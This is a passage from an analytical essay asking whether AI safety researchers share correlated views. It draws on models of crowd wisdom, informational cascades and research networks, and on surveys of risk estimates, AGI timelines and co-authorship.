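The essay also objects that the result depends on squaring the errors. Suppose two people miss in the same direction, by 1 and by 9, and the penalty is the square root of the error. Their penalties are 1 and 3, which average 2. The average of their guesses misses by 5, for a penalty of about 2.24, so it would be better to pick one of the two people at random. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) shows that averaging beats picking a random member whenever each extra unit of error adds more to the penalty than the one before.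 Even then, the average may be far from the truth.

Nobre and Fontanari (2020), in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, tested whether groups with more varied guesses are more accurate. They asked 105 students at the University of São Paulo to guess the number of candies in a jar, and another 139 to guess the length of a paper strip and the number of pages in a book. They then drew 10,000 random subgroups of each size they studied and compared the spread of each subgroup's guesses with its error. Spread and error were almost unrelated for the candies. They were weakly related for the paper strip, and the direction of the relationship changed as the subgroups grew.

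The students guessed separately, but many of them erred in the same direction. Their average guess was 531 for a jar of 636 candies and 561 for a book of 784 pages. Larger subgroups therefore converged more closely on a wrong answer. For the candies, a random subgroup of five had the best chance of coming within 5% of the truth, at 14%, and a single random student had a better chance than a subgroup of 20 or more.

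All the subgroups came from the same pool of science and engineering students, so their spread differed only by chance. The experiment cannot show the effect of including confectioners or printers, whose errors might have gone in the other direction. Critics of shared reading lists want that kind of diversity. Page's own claim is more modest than the popular version. He co-wrote a paper which says that an accurate group needs individual expertise as well as diversity (Page, 2012).

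### How copying can hide what people know

People who start with independent information can also end up with correlated views. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed how sensible people can end up ignoring their own evidence. In their model, people choose in turn between two options. Each person has a private piece of evidence that is more likely right than wrong, and can see what earlier people chose but not why.

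In a simple model, newcomers decide one after another whether a research idea is worth pursuing. Each has a private signal that is right two times in three. Ann decides first and follows her signal. Bob sees her choice and follows his own signal, even if it disagrees with hers. A disagreement leaves the evidence evenly balanced, and we assume that people then trust their own signal. Everyone watching can therefore infer both signals from the two choices.

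Carol decides third. If Ann and Bob both pursued the idea, she knows of two favourable signals, which outnumber her own even if hers is unfavourable. She therefore pursues the idea whatever her signal is, and the next person learns nothing from her choice. Dan is then in the same position as Carol, and so is everyone after him. If Ann and Bob disagreed, their signals cancel out and Carol decides as if she were first.

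The chance that both people in a pair have the right signal is 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9, and the chance that both have the wrong one is 1/9. In the other 4/9 of cases they disagree, and the process starts again with the next pair. A correct cascade is therefore four times as likely as a wrong one, so there is a 1 in 5 chance that everyone settles on the wrong answer. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) gives the general formula for the chance of a correct cascade as p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the chance that one person's signal is right. The result depends somewhat on the rule for ties. In the 1992 paper, undecided people toss a coin, which raises the chance of a wrong cascade to 2 in 7.

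A cascade is wrong less often than one person judging alone, who would be wrong a third of the time. But if 101 such people pooled their evidence, the majority would be wrong less than once in a thousand times. On average, fewer than four people act on their own evidence before the cascade begins, and everyone else's evidence is lost.

Cascades are easy to break. A cascade that a thousand people have joined may rest on only two signals, because the later choices added no information. One public piece of contrary evidence, as good as either signal, is enough to make the next person consult their own signal again. Errors learned from a shared text are probably harder to correct, because each person has read the reasons for them and been convinced.

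Cascades also depend on people revealing very little. If each newcomer announced an exact probability instead of a yes or no, later people could usually infer the newcomer's private signal and eventually learn the truth. Real people also copy less than the theory predicts. In an experiment, Okui found that participants gave too little weight to pooled information about others' choices and too much to their own information. This makes each person's own judgement worse, but it also reveals more private information to those who come later.

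### Choosing what to work on

A research community also has to decide which approaches to try, and in 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that what is sensible for each researcher can be bad for the community. Suppose ten researchers can choose between two methods. The more promising one has a 60% chance of success if all ten use it and a 55% chance if only seven do. The other has a 25% chance if the remaining three use it. If the researchers split seven to three, the chance that at least one method succeeds is about 66%, provided that the methods succeed or fail independently. But that split requires three researchers to work on the less promising method.

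Kitcher concluded that scientists who want fame may divide the work better than those who care only about truth, according to the lecture *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013). In the example, someone who joins nine others on the popular method has about a 6% chance of being the one who succeeds. Each of the three on the other method has about an 8% chance, so an ambitious researcher has a reason to choose it. According to the same lecture, Michael Strevens made a related argument about giving all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. These incentives work only if researchers can earn a living from an unpopular method. In a field with few funders, a method that those funders dislike may attract nobody.

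In a simulation published in 2007, the philosopher Kevin Zollman studied what happens when researchers also share results. Each researcher repeatedly chooses between a familiar treatment that works half the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time. The researchers do not know whether the new treatment is slightly better or slightly worse. They use whichever they currently think is better and update their beliefs on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. Once everyone has given up on the new treatment, no more evidence about it arrives, so they all keep using the worse one.

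When every researcher heard from all the others, the group reached agreement faster but more often agreed on the worse treatment. An unlucky run of results would reach everyone at once, and they would all stop testing the new treatment. When each researcher heard from only two neighbours, bad results spread more slowly, so somebody was usually still testing the new treatment when better results came in.

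In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, Zollman (2009) illustrated the danger with the history of research on stomach ulcers. Some doctors had long suspected that bacteria caused ulcers, but a 1954 study of more than a thousand patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and researchers largely dropped the idea until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s. Zollman found that a community can keep pursuing several ideas if its members either share less information or start with strong beliefs. When both conditions held, the members never came to agree. He concluded that diversity is most useful when it lasts for a while and then ends.

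*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the 2007 simulation with up to 100 researchers, much larger batches of data and bigger differences between the treatments, running each combination at least 10,000 times. Limiting communication made the group more reliable only when there were few researchers, each collected little data at a time, and the two treatments were almost equally good. In easier conditions it only slowed the group down. Collecting more data in each round also protects a group from an unlucky run of results, without restricting what its members share.

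Lu Hong and Scott Page claimed in 2004 that "diversity trumps ability". In their simulation, problem-solvers search a ring of numbered positions for the one with the highest value. Each uses its own short list of jumps, for example 3, 7 and 12 places ahead, and moves whenever a jump leads to a higher value. When none of its jumps helps, the next team member takes over from there. Teams of randomly chosen problem-solvers often beat teams of those who had scored best alone. The best scorers tended to use similar jumps, so they got stuck in the same places.

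Hong and Page also proved a theorem with the same message, which the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticised in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in 2014. The theorem assumes that whenever the search gets stuck short of the best answer, at least one available problem-solver can improve on the result. A random team drawn from a large enough pool will almost certainly include every type of problem-solver it needs, and a team with all those types always finds the best answer. As the pool grows, the team of the "best" comes to consist of copies of one problem-solver. Thompson argued that comparing these two teams gives no mathematical support to claims about diversity in human groups.

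Romaniega (2023) extended this criticism and proved an "ability trumps diversity" theorem by choosing different assumptions. The simulation is harder to dismiss, but its result also depends on its set-up. The values around Hong and Page's ring are random, so skill at one problem is of little use on the next. In later simulations with smoother landscapes, where nearby positions have similar values, the more able teams often won. The explanation for why the best scorers failed still holds. People who have learned the same methods are likely to get stuck in the same place, and adding another of them will not help.

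### Which assumptions fit AI safety?

Of the ideas in these models, the common cause applies best to AI safety. An introductory course gives people the same concepts, methods and hypotheses, which correlate their votes even when they never consult one another. Forums, shared offices and a small number of funders are also common causes.

Researchers at one organisation, or from one year's course, probably share more errors than researchers picked at random from the whole field, so the assumption that every pair of people is equally correlated fits badly. Suppose the field consists of ten groups of ten people, with a correlation of 0.5 inside each group and 0.1 between groups. By the same arithmetic as before, these 100 people are equivalent to about 6.9 independent ones. Doubling the size of every group raises this only to 7.0, while adding ten new groups of ten raises it to 8.2. Adding a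 new group with a different background therefore does more to increase independent judgement in the field than recruiting more people into the existing groups.

Adding people to a group improves its judgement least when everyone interprets the same fixed evidence. It helps more when people can produce new evidence, as researchers do when they run separate experiments on current AI models. Claims about systems that nobody has built yet still rest mostly on a fixed set of arguments, so having a thousand more people read them would add little. Even experiments may share a flaw, for instance if every team uses the same test and it does not measure what they think it does.

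AI safety researchers argue with each other rather than vote or average their opinions, and one good objection can change many minds at once. A search for errors might therefore be a better model of how they reach a judgement. If each of 50 readers has an independent 5% chance of noticing a flaw in an argument, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them will. If their shared training makes all of them overlook that kind of flaw, the chance is close to zero, however carefully they read. In this model, adding one outsider can help more than it would if the group averaged its opinions, as long as the others listen. Discussion also makes individuals better informed, and shared training may do the same, which could offset some of the loss of independence.

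Cascades are a more plausible explanation for where people in the field choose to work than for what established researchers believe about arguments they have examined. A student who sees which research agenda other able people have joined, but not what persuaded them, is in much the same position as Carol. But someone who reads a long published argument with a probability attached can check the reasons.

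Parts of alignment research may fall into the narrow range where Zollman's result holds, because on some questions few people are working, results come slowly, and it is hard to tell which approach is better. But the researchers in Zollman's model already know what the options are and receive honest data about each one they try. Hong and Page make a stronger assumption, that problem-solvers always agree on whether a new answer is better than the old one. A pre-paradigmatic field lacks that agreement, and its most serious shared error might be failing to think of an option, which delaying the sharing of results would not fix.

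None of these models gives the value of r for AI safety. Surveys can measure how much researchers agree, but measuring how much their errors agree requires knowing the right answers. For forecasts whose dates have passed, one can check whether people who read the same things also missed in the same direction. For claims about systems that do not yet exist, one can only guess r, and the guess greatly affects the result. In the table above, 100 people are equivalent to about 17 independent ones if r is 0.05 and to two if it is 0.5.

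## How alike are views inside AI safety?

People in AI safety disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe and how one would happen. They disagree less about when AGI will arrive, and very few think the danger is negligible. The evidence comes from a handful of mostly small surveys with self-selected respondents, but these can still test the claim that everyone in the field thinks alike.

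### Surveys from 2020 and 2021

In August 2020, three researchers sent a survey to 135 prominent people in AI safety and AI governance, many of them at organisations such as MIRI, Open Philanthropy and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and 75 (56%) replied. The survey asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability that each of five scenarios was the cause. In the first, taken from *Superintelligence*, a single hostile AI quickly becomes able to take over the world. Two more came from Christiano's "What Failure Looks Like". In one, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and in the other, they accidentally learn to seek influence and later fail disastrously. The last two were deliberate misuse of AI and a war that AI had made worse. Respondents could also assign probability to "other scenarios".

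Respondents' estimates varied widely, although the median probability for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%. For the *Superintelligence* scenario, a quarter of respondents gave 5% or less and another quarter gave 20% or more. Each scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. Respondents also had little confidence in their estimates. The median confidence rating was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die).

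Since their first year in the field, most respondents (69%) had lowered their estimate for the main scenario in *Superintelligence*, a book that many newcomers read. Some may have done so only because other disasters now seemed likely to happen first.

The survey is less informative about whether respondents shared a framing. Three of the five scenarios came from two texts that newcomers often read, and everyone had to assume that AI had caused a catastrophe. But "other scenarios" had the highest median, at 20%, and most of those that respondents described had no public write-up. So at least some people in the field were thinking about dangers they had not found on a reading list.

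*"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports a May 2021 survey sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. They were asked how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been, first because of too little technical safety research, and second because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Forty-four people, or about 38%, answered. The medians were 20% for the first question and 30% for the second, and individual answers ranged from about 2% to 98%.

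Some of that spread came from the wording. One respondent answered 50% to the second question but added that the answer would be about 15% on a narrower reading. Others were unsure whether "drastically" worse included a future that was good but could have been far better. Two people can therefore give very different numbers while expecting much the same future, or give similar numbers while expecting different futures.

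Bensinger worked at MIRI and was known to think the risk was high, which may have affected who replied and what they wrote. No respondent listed DeepMind as their employer, although the survey had been sent there.

### What researchers think their colleagues think

Before seeing the answers, Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% chance to an outcome close to the one in the first question. Of the 19 respondents in that group, 11 (58%) did. Nineteen people are too few to give a precise figure, and the prediction dated from 2017, but Bensinger, who knew the field well, had overestimated how much its members agreed.

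A larger survey in 2024 found similar mistakes. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, by AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research, reports the answers of about 125 alignment researchers. They rated their agreement with statements such as "I think X" on a five-point scale, and later rated the same statements in the form "I think the community believes X". This let the company compare what researchers believed with what they thought others believed.

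Most respondents did not expect AGI within five years, but they thought their colleagues did. They thought the community saw safety research and work on making AI more capable as incompatible, though most respondents did not. They also underestimated how hopeful their colleagues were about making significant progress on alignment before AGI.

Social psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance when members of a group misjudge what most of the others believe. Suppose that 30 of 100 researchers expect AGI within five years, and that those 30 write most of the widely read posts. A newcomer who judges by the posts will think that most of the field expects AGI soon. If the newcomer then defers to the field, they will adopt a view that most of its members do not share, and the next survey will count them among those who hold it. If enough newcomers do this, a minority view can become the majority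 view without any new evidence.

The company's parallel survey of about 250 effective altruists suggests that such impressions come from what large funders support, which is easier to see than what everyone else privately thinks. Respondents expected the community to rate AI risk among its most promising causes, but on average they rated global health and animal welfare higher. Their predictions matched the movement's funding more closely than its members' opinions.

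Alignment researchers did predict correctly which kinds of research their colleagues found promising. Both the actual and the predicted rankings put model evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) at the top and theoretical work near the bottom. Perhaps these preferences were easier to predict because people reveal them in the work they publish. Respondents generally disagreed that current research agendas cover the plausible approaches to alignment well, and they doubted that the field was on track to solve alignment before AGI. More than 55% wanted the field to draw on more disciplines.

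Respondents were alike in other ways too. Men outnumbered women by almost nine to one, most respondents were under 30, and only four called themselves conservative. Newer entrants may be more mixed. At MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring researchers with mentors, men outnumbered women by 12 to one among mentors in winter 2023–24, four to one among the people they trained, and 2.6 to one among applicants for the following summer, according to a reply on the programme's behalf.

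AE Studio recruited respondents by posting on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, so the response rate is unknown. One researcher, who gave up on the questionnaire because it was too long, suspected that mainly junior people had finished it. AE Studio replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work, about 75% had done it for more than a year, and 18% led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. The objection still matters for respondents' predictions of their colleagues' views. If they were thinking of senior colleagues who did not take part, those predictions may have been right.

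### Leaders of the field in 2026

The most recent survey of insiders covers people with more influence. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity's future. In February 2026, the organisers asked attendees about risk, dates and priorities, and 59 agreed to make their answers public.

Respondents' median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%. A quarter of respondents gave 14% or less, a quarter gave 50% or more, and nine gave at least 70%. A person at 5% thinks humanity is 19 times as likely to avoid this outcome as to suffer it, and a person at 95% thinks the reverse. To move from 5% to 95%, someone would need evidence that is 361 times as likely if disaster is coming as if it is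 not.

Some attendees again interpreted the question differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

Attendees agreed more closely on when AGI would arrive. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2033, and the middle half of answers fell between 2031 and 2036. People who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences over dates account for about 6% of the variation in estimates of risk.

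The organisers also asked where the community should put more or less of its resources. Respondents agreed most clearly about takeovers by people who use AI, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more work on this, although a critic pointed out that the organisers had recommended memos arguing for such work. Respondents leaned slightly towards less work on takeover by misaligned AI, the main subject of the field's founding texts. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more, and those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less. Attendees could also choose up to three of 14 areas for significant extra investment. Advocacy and policy were among the favourites, and only 15% chose technical safety research.

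These answers suggest that the group no longer just repeats *Superintelligence*. But they may not show a loss of interest in misalignment, because the organisers asked how current spending should change. Someone who thinks misaligned AI is the greatest danger may also think it already gets a large enough share of that spending.

### Comparison with other AI researchers

Whether AI safety is unusually uniform depends on what it is compared with. The longest-running series of surveys covers people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals, most of whom do not work on safety. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, describes the newest round, which the research group AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The group invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response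 rate of 10%. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 replies. The group thinks the sample contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at these venues.

The table sets the researchers' estimates of extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, beside those of other groups.

| Who answered | Number | Median | Mean |
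|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 1,489 | 10% | about 18% |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | 59 | 25% | 34.1% |

The questions differ in two ways that partly offset each other. AI researchers estimated the risk from AI over any time period, while summit attendees estimated the risk of disaster from any cause before 2100.

The Summit attendees' estimates covered most of the scale, but hardly any of the low end, where a large share of AI researchers put theirs. In 2023, at least half of the AI researchers gave 5% or less, while no attendee gave less than 5%. In the newer survey, according to Portfolio, 49% of researchers gave less than 10% and only 26% gave 25% or more, compared with at least half of the attendees.

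Selection could explain this even if shared reading had no influence, since someone who thinks the risk is one in a thousand has little reason to spend a career on it. Such selection can be strong. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public Harvard event on the subject gave an average estimate of 50.5% before it began, well above that of the leaders at the Summit. AI researchers may select themselves in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

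AI safety is far from a monoculture in its conclusions about risk when compared with language models, which give nearly uniform answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the question the researchers had answered. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. At the Summit, even the middle half of answers ranged from 14% to 50%.

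On dates, though, the Summit attendees' answers were closer together than AI researchers' answers. One reader of the Summit results estimated from a graph in the 2023 survey that the middle half of AI researchers' dates for full automation ran from around 2045 to beyond 2120. The middle half of the attendees' dates for automating 90% of roles covered five years. Part of this gap must come from the definitions, because full automation is a much stricter test.

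AI researchers' forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. AI Impacts asks some researchers when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do this for any occupation. Automating every occupation should take no longer than automating every task, since occupations consist of tasks. Yet in the latest survey, the median dates were 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. The Summit's definition is similar to the one about occupations but sets a lower bar, so its median of 2033 is not exactly comparable with either date.

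A panel of experts surveyed a few months later gives a closer comparison in time. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The panel's definition of AGI left out physical work, which several Summit attendees said had pushed their own dates later, but it was stricter in requiring the AI to beat nine out of ten professionals in every non-physical occupation. Even allowing for the stricter requirement, the 17-year gap suggests that the attendees expected AGI sooner than other experts.

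The same panel's estimates of risk are harder to compare with the Summit's. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the institute asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if rapidly. Humanity could lose control of its future without so many deaths, so these lower figures do not necessarily contradict the attendees' 25%.

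Many junior people seem to share the leaders' expectations. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of volunteer forecasters, many of them early in AI careers. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Epoch calls this combination of views fairly common in the AI safety community.

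Forecasters whose median dates are close together can still be very uncertain. Two of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, for instance, gave 80% ranges for the arrival of superintelligence of 2027 to 2195 and 2028 to 2165. The Summit survey asked attendees for the dates by which they gave AGI a 25% and a 50% chance of arriving, and neither date shows how long they think it might take if progress stalls.

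Some differences between AI safety and the rest of AI research may be shrinking. More than 60% of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's 2024 survey supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. The wider profession's opinions on AGI are unsettled. The Romanian site Playtech, in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, covered an October poll of 103 researchers that defined AGI as AI that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks. About 22% of respondents thought AGI already existed, and 4% thought it impossible. The sample was small, so the percentages are rough.

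### Are there several schools of thought?

A field-wide average could hide groups that disagree with each other. People in AI safety often describe such groups, which they call clusters or scenes, but draw the boundaries differently.

One well-known map comes from a short post on LessWrong. The writer found views on AGI "suspiciously correlated" and suspected that many people had picked them up from friends and popular writing without much independent reasoning. The post described two especially influential clusters:

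- MIRI, LessWrong and campaign groups such as PauseAI think that catastrophe is likely and want to pause or stop the development of advanced AI.
- Constellation (a shared research centre in Berkeley), Redwood, METR and Anthropic work on practical safety techniques and try to make the best of the path that AI companies are already on.

The post praised Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI, for creating a third culture. In the writer's account, people there expected AGI to take a long time and then cause explosive economic growth, were optimistic about alignment, and worried about excessive regulation. The writer wanted more groups like it, because people who share background assumptions can work out unusual ideas without defending their premises each time. People who don't share those assumptions may also notice flaws that the group has missed.

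Several readers disputed the map. One counted the Google DeepMind safety team as a separate scene and thought it was closest to the Constellation scene. Another thought that DeepMind's safety researchers were at least as similar to the Constellation group as Anthropic's safety researchers were, but that Anthropic as a company had little concern about misalignment and held very different beliefs from that group. This reader would bet that people within the combined DeepMind and Constellation cluster differed from one another more than the two groups differed on average.

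A commenter on the Summit results divided the field differently again, treating MIRI and PauseAI as separate clusters and Anthropic as distinct from Constellation. The list also included academic machine learning and a loosely defined group that studies safety as a social and political problem. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five clusters were decently represented at the meeting. Another critic thought the people invited represented roughly 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. If these guesses are right, the Summit survey understates disagreement across the field.

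A survey could settle the bet about DeepMind and Constellation by measuring how much of the variance in people's answers is between clusters. The total variance equals the variance between the clusters' averages plus the average variance within them. Suppose two clusters of equal size give average estimates of 10% and 50%, and answers within each have a standard deviation of 20 points. The variance between clusters and the variance within them are then both 20², or 400, so membership explains half of the disagreement, and the clusters would be real schools of thought, at least on this question. If the averages were 20% and 30%, the variance between clusters would be only 25. Membership would then explain about 6% of the disagreement, and the cluster names would indicate little more than who works near whom.

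No published survey reports enough answers by cluster to make this calculation. Bensinger recorded respondents' employers, but only 27 people named one, and five of them worked at MIRI.

Individuals at the leading companies have publicly expressed similar views on whether the risk deserves attention, though their estimates of it vary. After a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about extinction, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, put the chance of extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists higher estimates. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Irving, who entered the field without the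 standard reading, gave about 50% without specifying a time span.

Irving's estimate came from a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. In the same series, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave an estimate of at least 10%. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts and that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview. The estimates also cover different periods and conditions, so they cannot show whether one company's staff worry more than another's.

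Even clusters that reach opposite conclusions may share a framing. One reader thought that Epoch had combined existing positions in a new way, but that the questions it addressed came mostly from MIRI and LessWrong. If so, Epoch may also have inherited some of their assumptions.

Separate cultures can also become closed to one another. A critic recalled that people at Epoch reacted with distaste instead of curiosity to the suggestion that AGI might come soon. Someone from Epoch disputed this and said their own forecasts had moved earlier. Another reader compared the disagreement to the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's account of rival traditions, in which each side judges the other by its own standards and finds it confusing. On this view, well-informed critics of LessWrong often seem irrelevant to people there because the two sides start from different assumptions.

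### Who works with whom

Co-authorship records show who works together without relying on self-reports. Collaboration is one way for ideas and errors to spread, but co-authorship does not show whether collaborators think alike.

Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined the divide between AI safety and AI ethics in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and had a language model discard irrelevant results, which left 6,442 papers. They counted a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if it matched terms from only one list, and as mixed otherwise. They then linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with just one paper.

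In this network, 83.1% of links joined authors of the same type, a pattern called homophily. Of the pairs made up of a safety author and an ethics author, 16.9% were connected within five co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% if the labels were assigned at random. The two communities are therefore further apart than they would be by chance, which fits the near absence of AI ethics writers from the reading lists.

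Roytburg and Miller also conclude that a few people connect the two communities. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. But when the researchers shuffled the labels at random, the same authors still lay on 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few authors have many co-authors, whatever their subject. The network also looks less divided when one counts people. About half of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers had published work that matched both lists.

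The study covers a broader field than the community this debate is about. Its search included topics such as robustness, which many machine learning researchers study without having read Bostrom or Yudkowsky, and left out preprints and forum posts, where much of that community publishes. Its results are better evidence about the distance between safety and ethics than about the variety of opinion within safety.

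*What holds AI safety together?* (2026), by two doctoral students in social science, maps 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. More than 95% of the authors belonged to a single connected network. Fewer than 10% had more than one affiliation across the papers, but they were heavily overrepresented among those who most often lay on the shortest path between two others in the network, whichever cut-off the students used to define that group. Most of them had changed sector in mid-career.

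Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced more papers than any other institutions but were less central than elite universities, because their staff wrote more with one another. The students describe AI safety as a "trading zone", where companies, universities and non-profits exchange knowledge, money and computing power but remain independent. This differs from the closed community that critics describe, although a few people who move between institutions could carry the same assumptions to all of them.

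The students chose the papers by hand, and several readers thought this had shaped the result. The students started from landmark papers, followed prominent researchers and forums, and checked their choices against four reading lists, including Barak's Harvard syllabus and the references in Hendrycks's textbook. The map therefore shows who wrote the field's standard works, and it would leave out researchers whose work the field ignores, who might hold the most unusual views.

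One reader noted that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers and that adding the output of similar programmes would at least double the collection of 200. These programmes use mentors from other institutions, and their trainees may list the university where they are enrolled, so universities may look more central than they are. Another reader observed that roughly 5,000 papers cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which is just one of the 200.

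The students replied that choosing papers by keyword would distort the results in a different way, and that citations are harder to interpret than co-authorship because people also cite work they reject. They plan to repeat the analysis on a larger collection. They are also considering a comparison with research on making AI more capable. Without one, nobody can tell whether AI safety's single connected network is unusual.

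## Does the reading cause the agreement, or do like-minded people choose the reading?

At least five things could explain why AI safety researchers expect AGI soon and see a substantial risk in it. The texts may have persuaded them. They may have leaned that way already and looked for texts that supported their view. They may have adopted the view from a few people they trust, or belong to a community where jobs, money and friendships come more easily to those who share it. Or they may have reached it independently, in which case their agreement is much better evidence that the view is right.

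| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Reading changes minds | People who receive a text at random end up with different views from people who receive another |
| Like-minded people choose the reading | Newcomers hold the view before they open the first text, and people who disagree read it without moving |
| People defer to trusted names | Views change when a trusted person's view changes, even without a new argument |
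| Jobs, funders, friends and places reward some views | Views follow employers and funders, and people keep their doubts private |
| People reason separately to the same answer | People outside the community, who do not know its texts, give the same answer |

Reading can persuade some people even as like-minded people choose the reading and unpersuaded readers drop out. Suppose a university has 1,000 computing students, 200 of whom already worry about AI. Half of the worried students and 5% of the others join a reading group, so it starts with 100 worried members and 40 unworried ones. The reading persuades ten of the 40, and half of the remaining 30 lose interest and leave. At the end, 110 of the 125 members are worried, or 88%. Of the 860 students who never joined, 100 are worried, or about 12%. Someone who compared the two groups might credit the reading with the whole difference, although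 it persuaded only ten students.

A group that forms through selection can share errors just as easily as one that forms through persuasion. If 1,000 people read a flawed argument and only the 100 who find it convincing go into AI safety, everyone in AI safety will accept it, and an observer would need to talk to the other 900 to hear disagreement. The remedy would be different, though, because changing the syllabus does little if recruits arrive already convinced.

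### People who know the concepts worry more

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of them academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field asked them how well they knew eight concepts and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI. Four of the concepts came from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, Bostrom's argument that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to protect themselves.

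21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Of those who knew scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors) well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

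Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from disagreement with its premises. The data fit that account and others equally well. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and people who work on safety pick up the terms at work. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim about overstated risks was weak, at −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

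The correlation between familiarity with safety concepts and disagreement that people overstate the risks may come largely from one small group. About a tenth of the respondents were safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through a single fellowship in Cambridge. They knew the safety concepts much better than the others did and rated the claim that people overstate the risks at 1.57 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Ten such people could produce much of a correlation of this size even if familiarity made no difference to anybody else.

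In AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, those who had thought more about human-level AI saw more risk of extinction and were keener on safety research, according to *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*. They may have become worried by thinking about the subject, or thought about it because they were already worried. Researchers who took their first degree in North America also gave higher probabilities of a very bad outcome than those who studied in Europe or Asia. Different reading might explain some of that gap, but so might many other differences between the places where people live and work.

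### What happens when people meet the arguments

An experiment can remove the selection problem by assigning reading at random, and Field's survey included a small one. Each respondent read one of four short passages. Three were warnings: Stuart Russell's summary of alignment worries, Bill Joy's essay on dangerous technologies, and part of "Situational Awareness", which describes a dramatic near future. The fourth was a *WIRED* article about preventing malicious use of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. Their concern rose slightly, by similar amounts for all four passages, and chance could explain the change.

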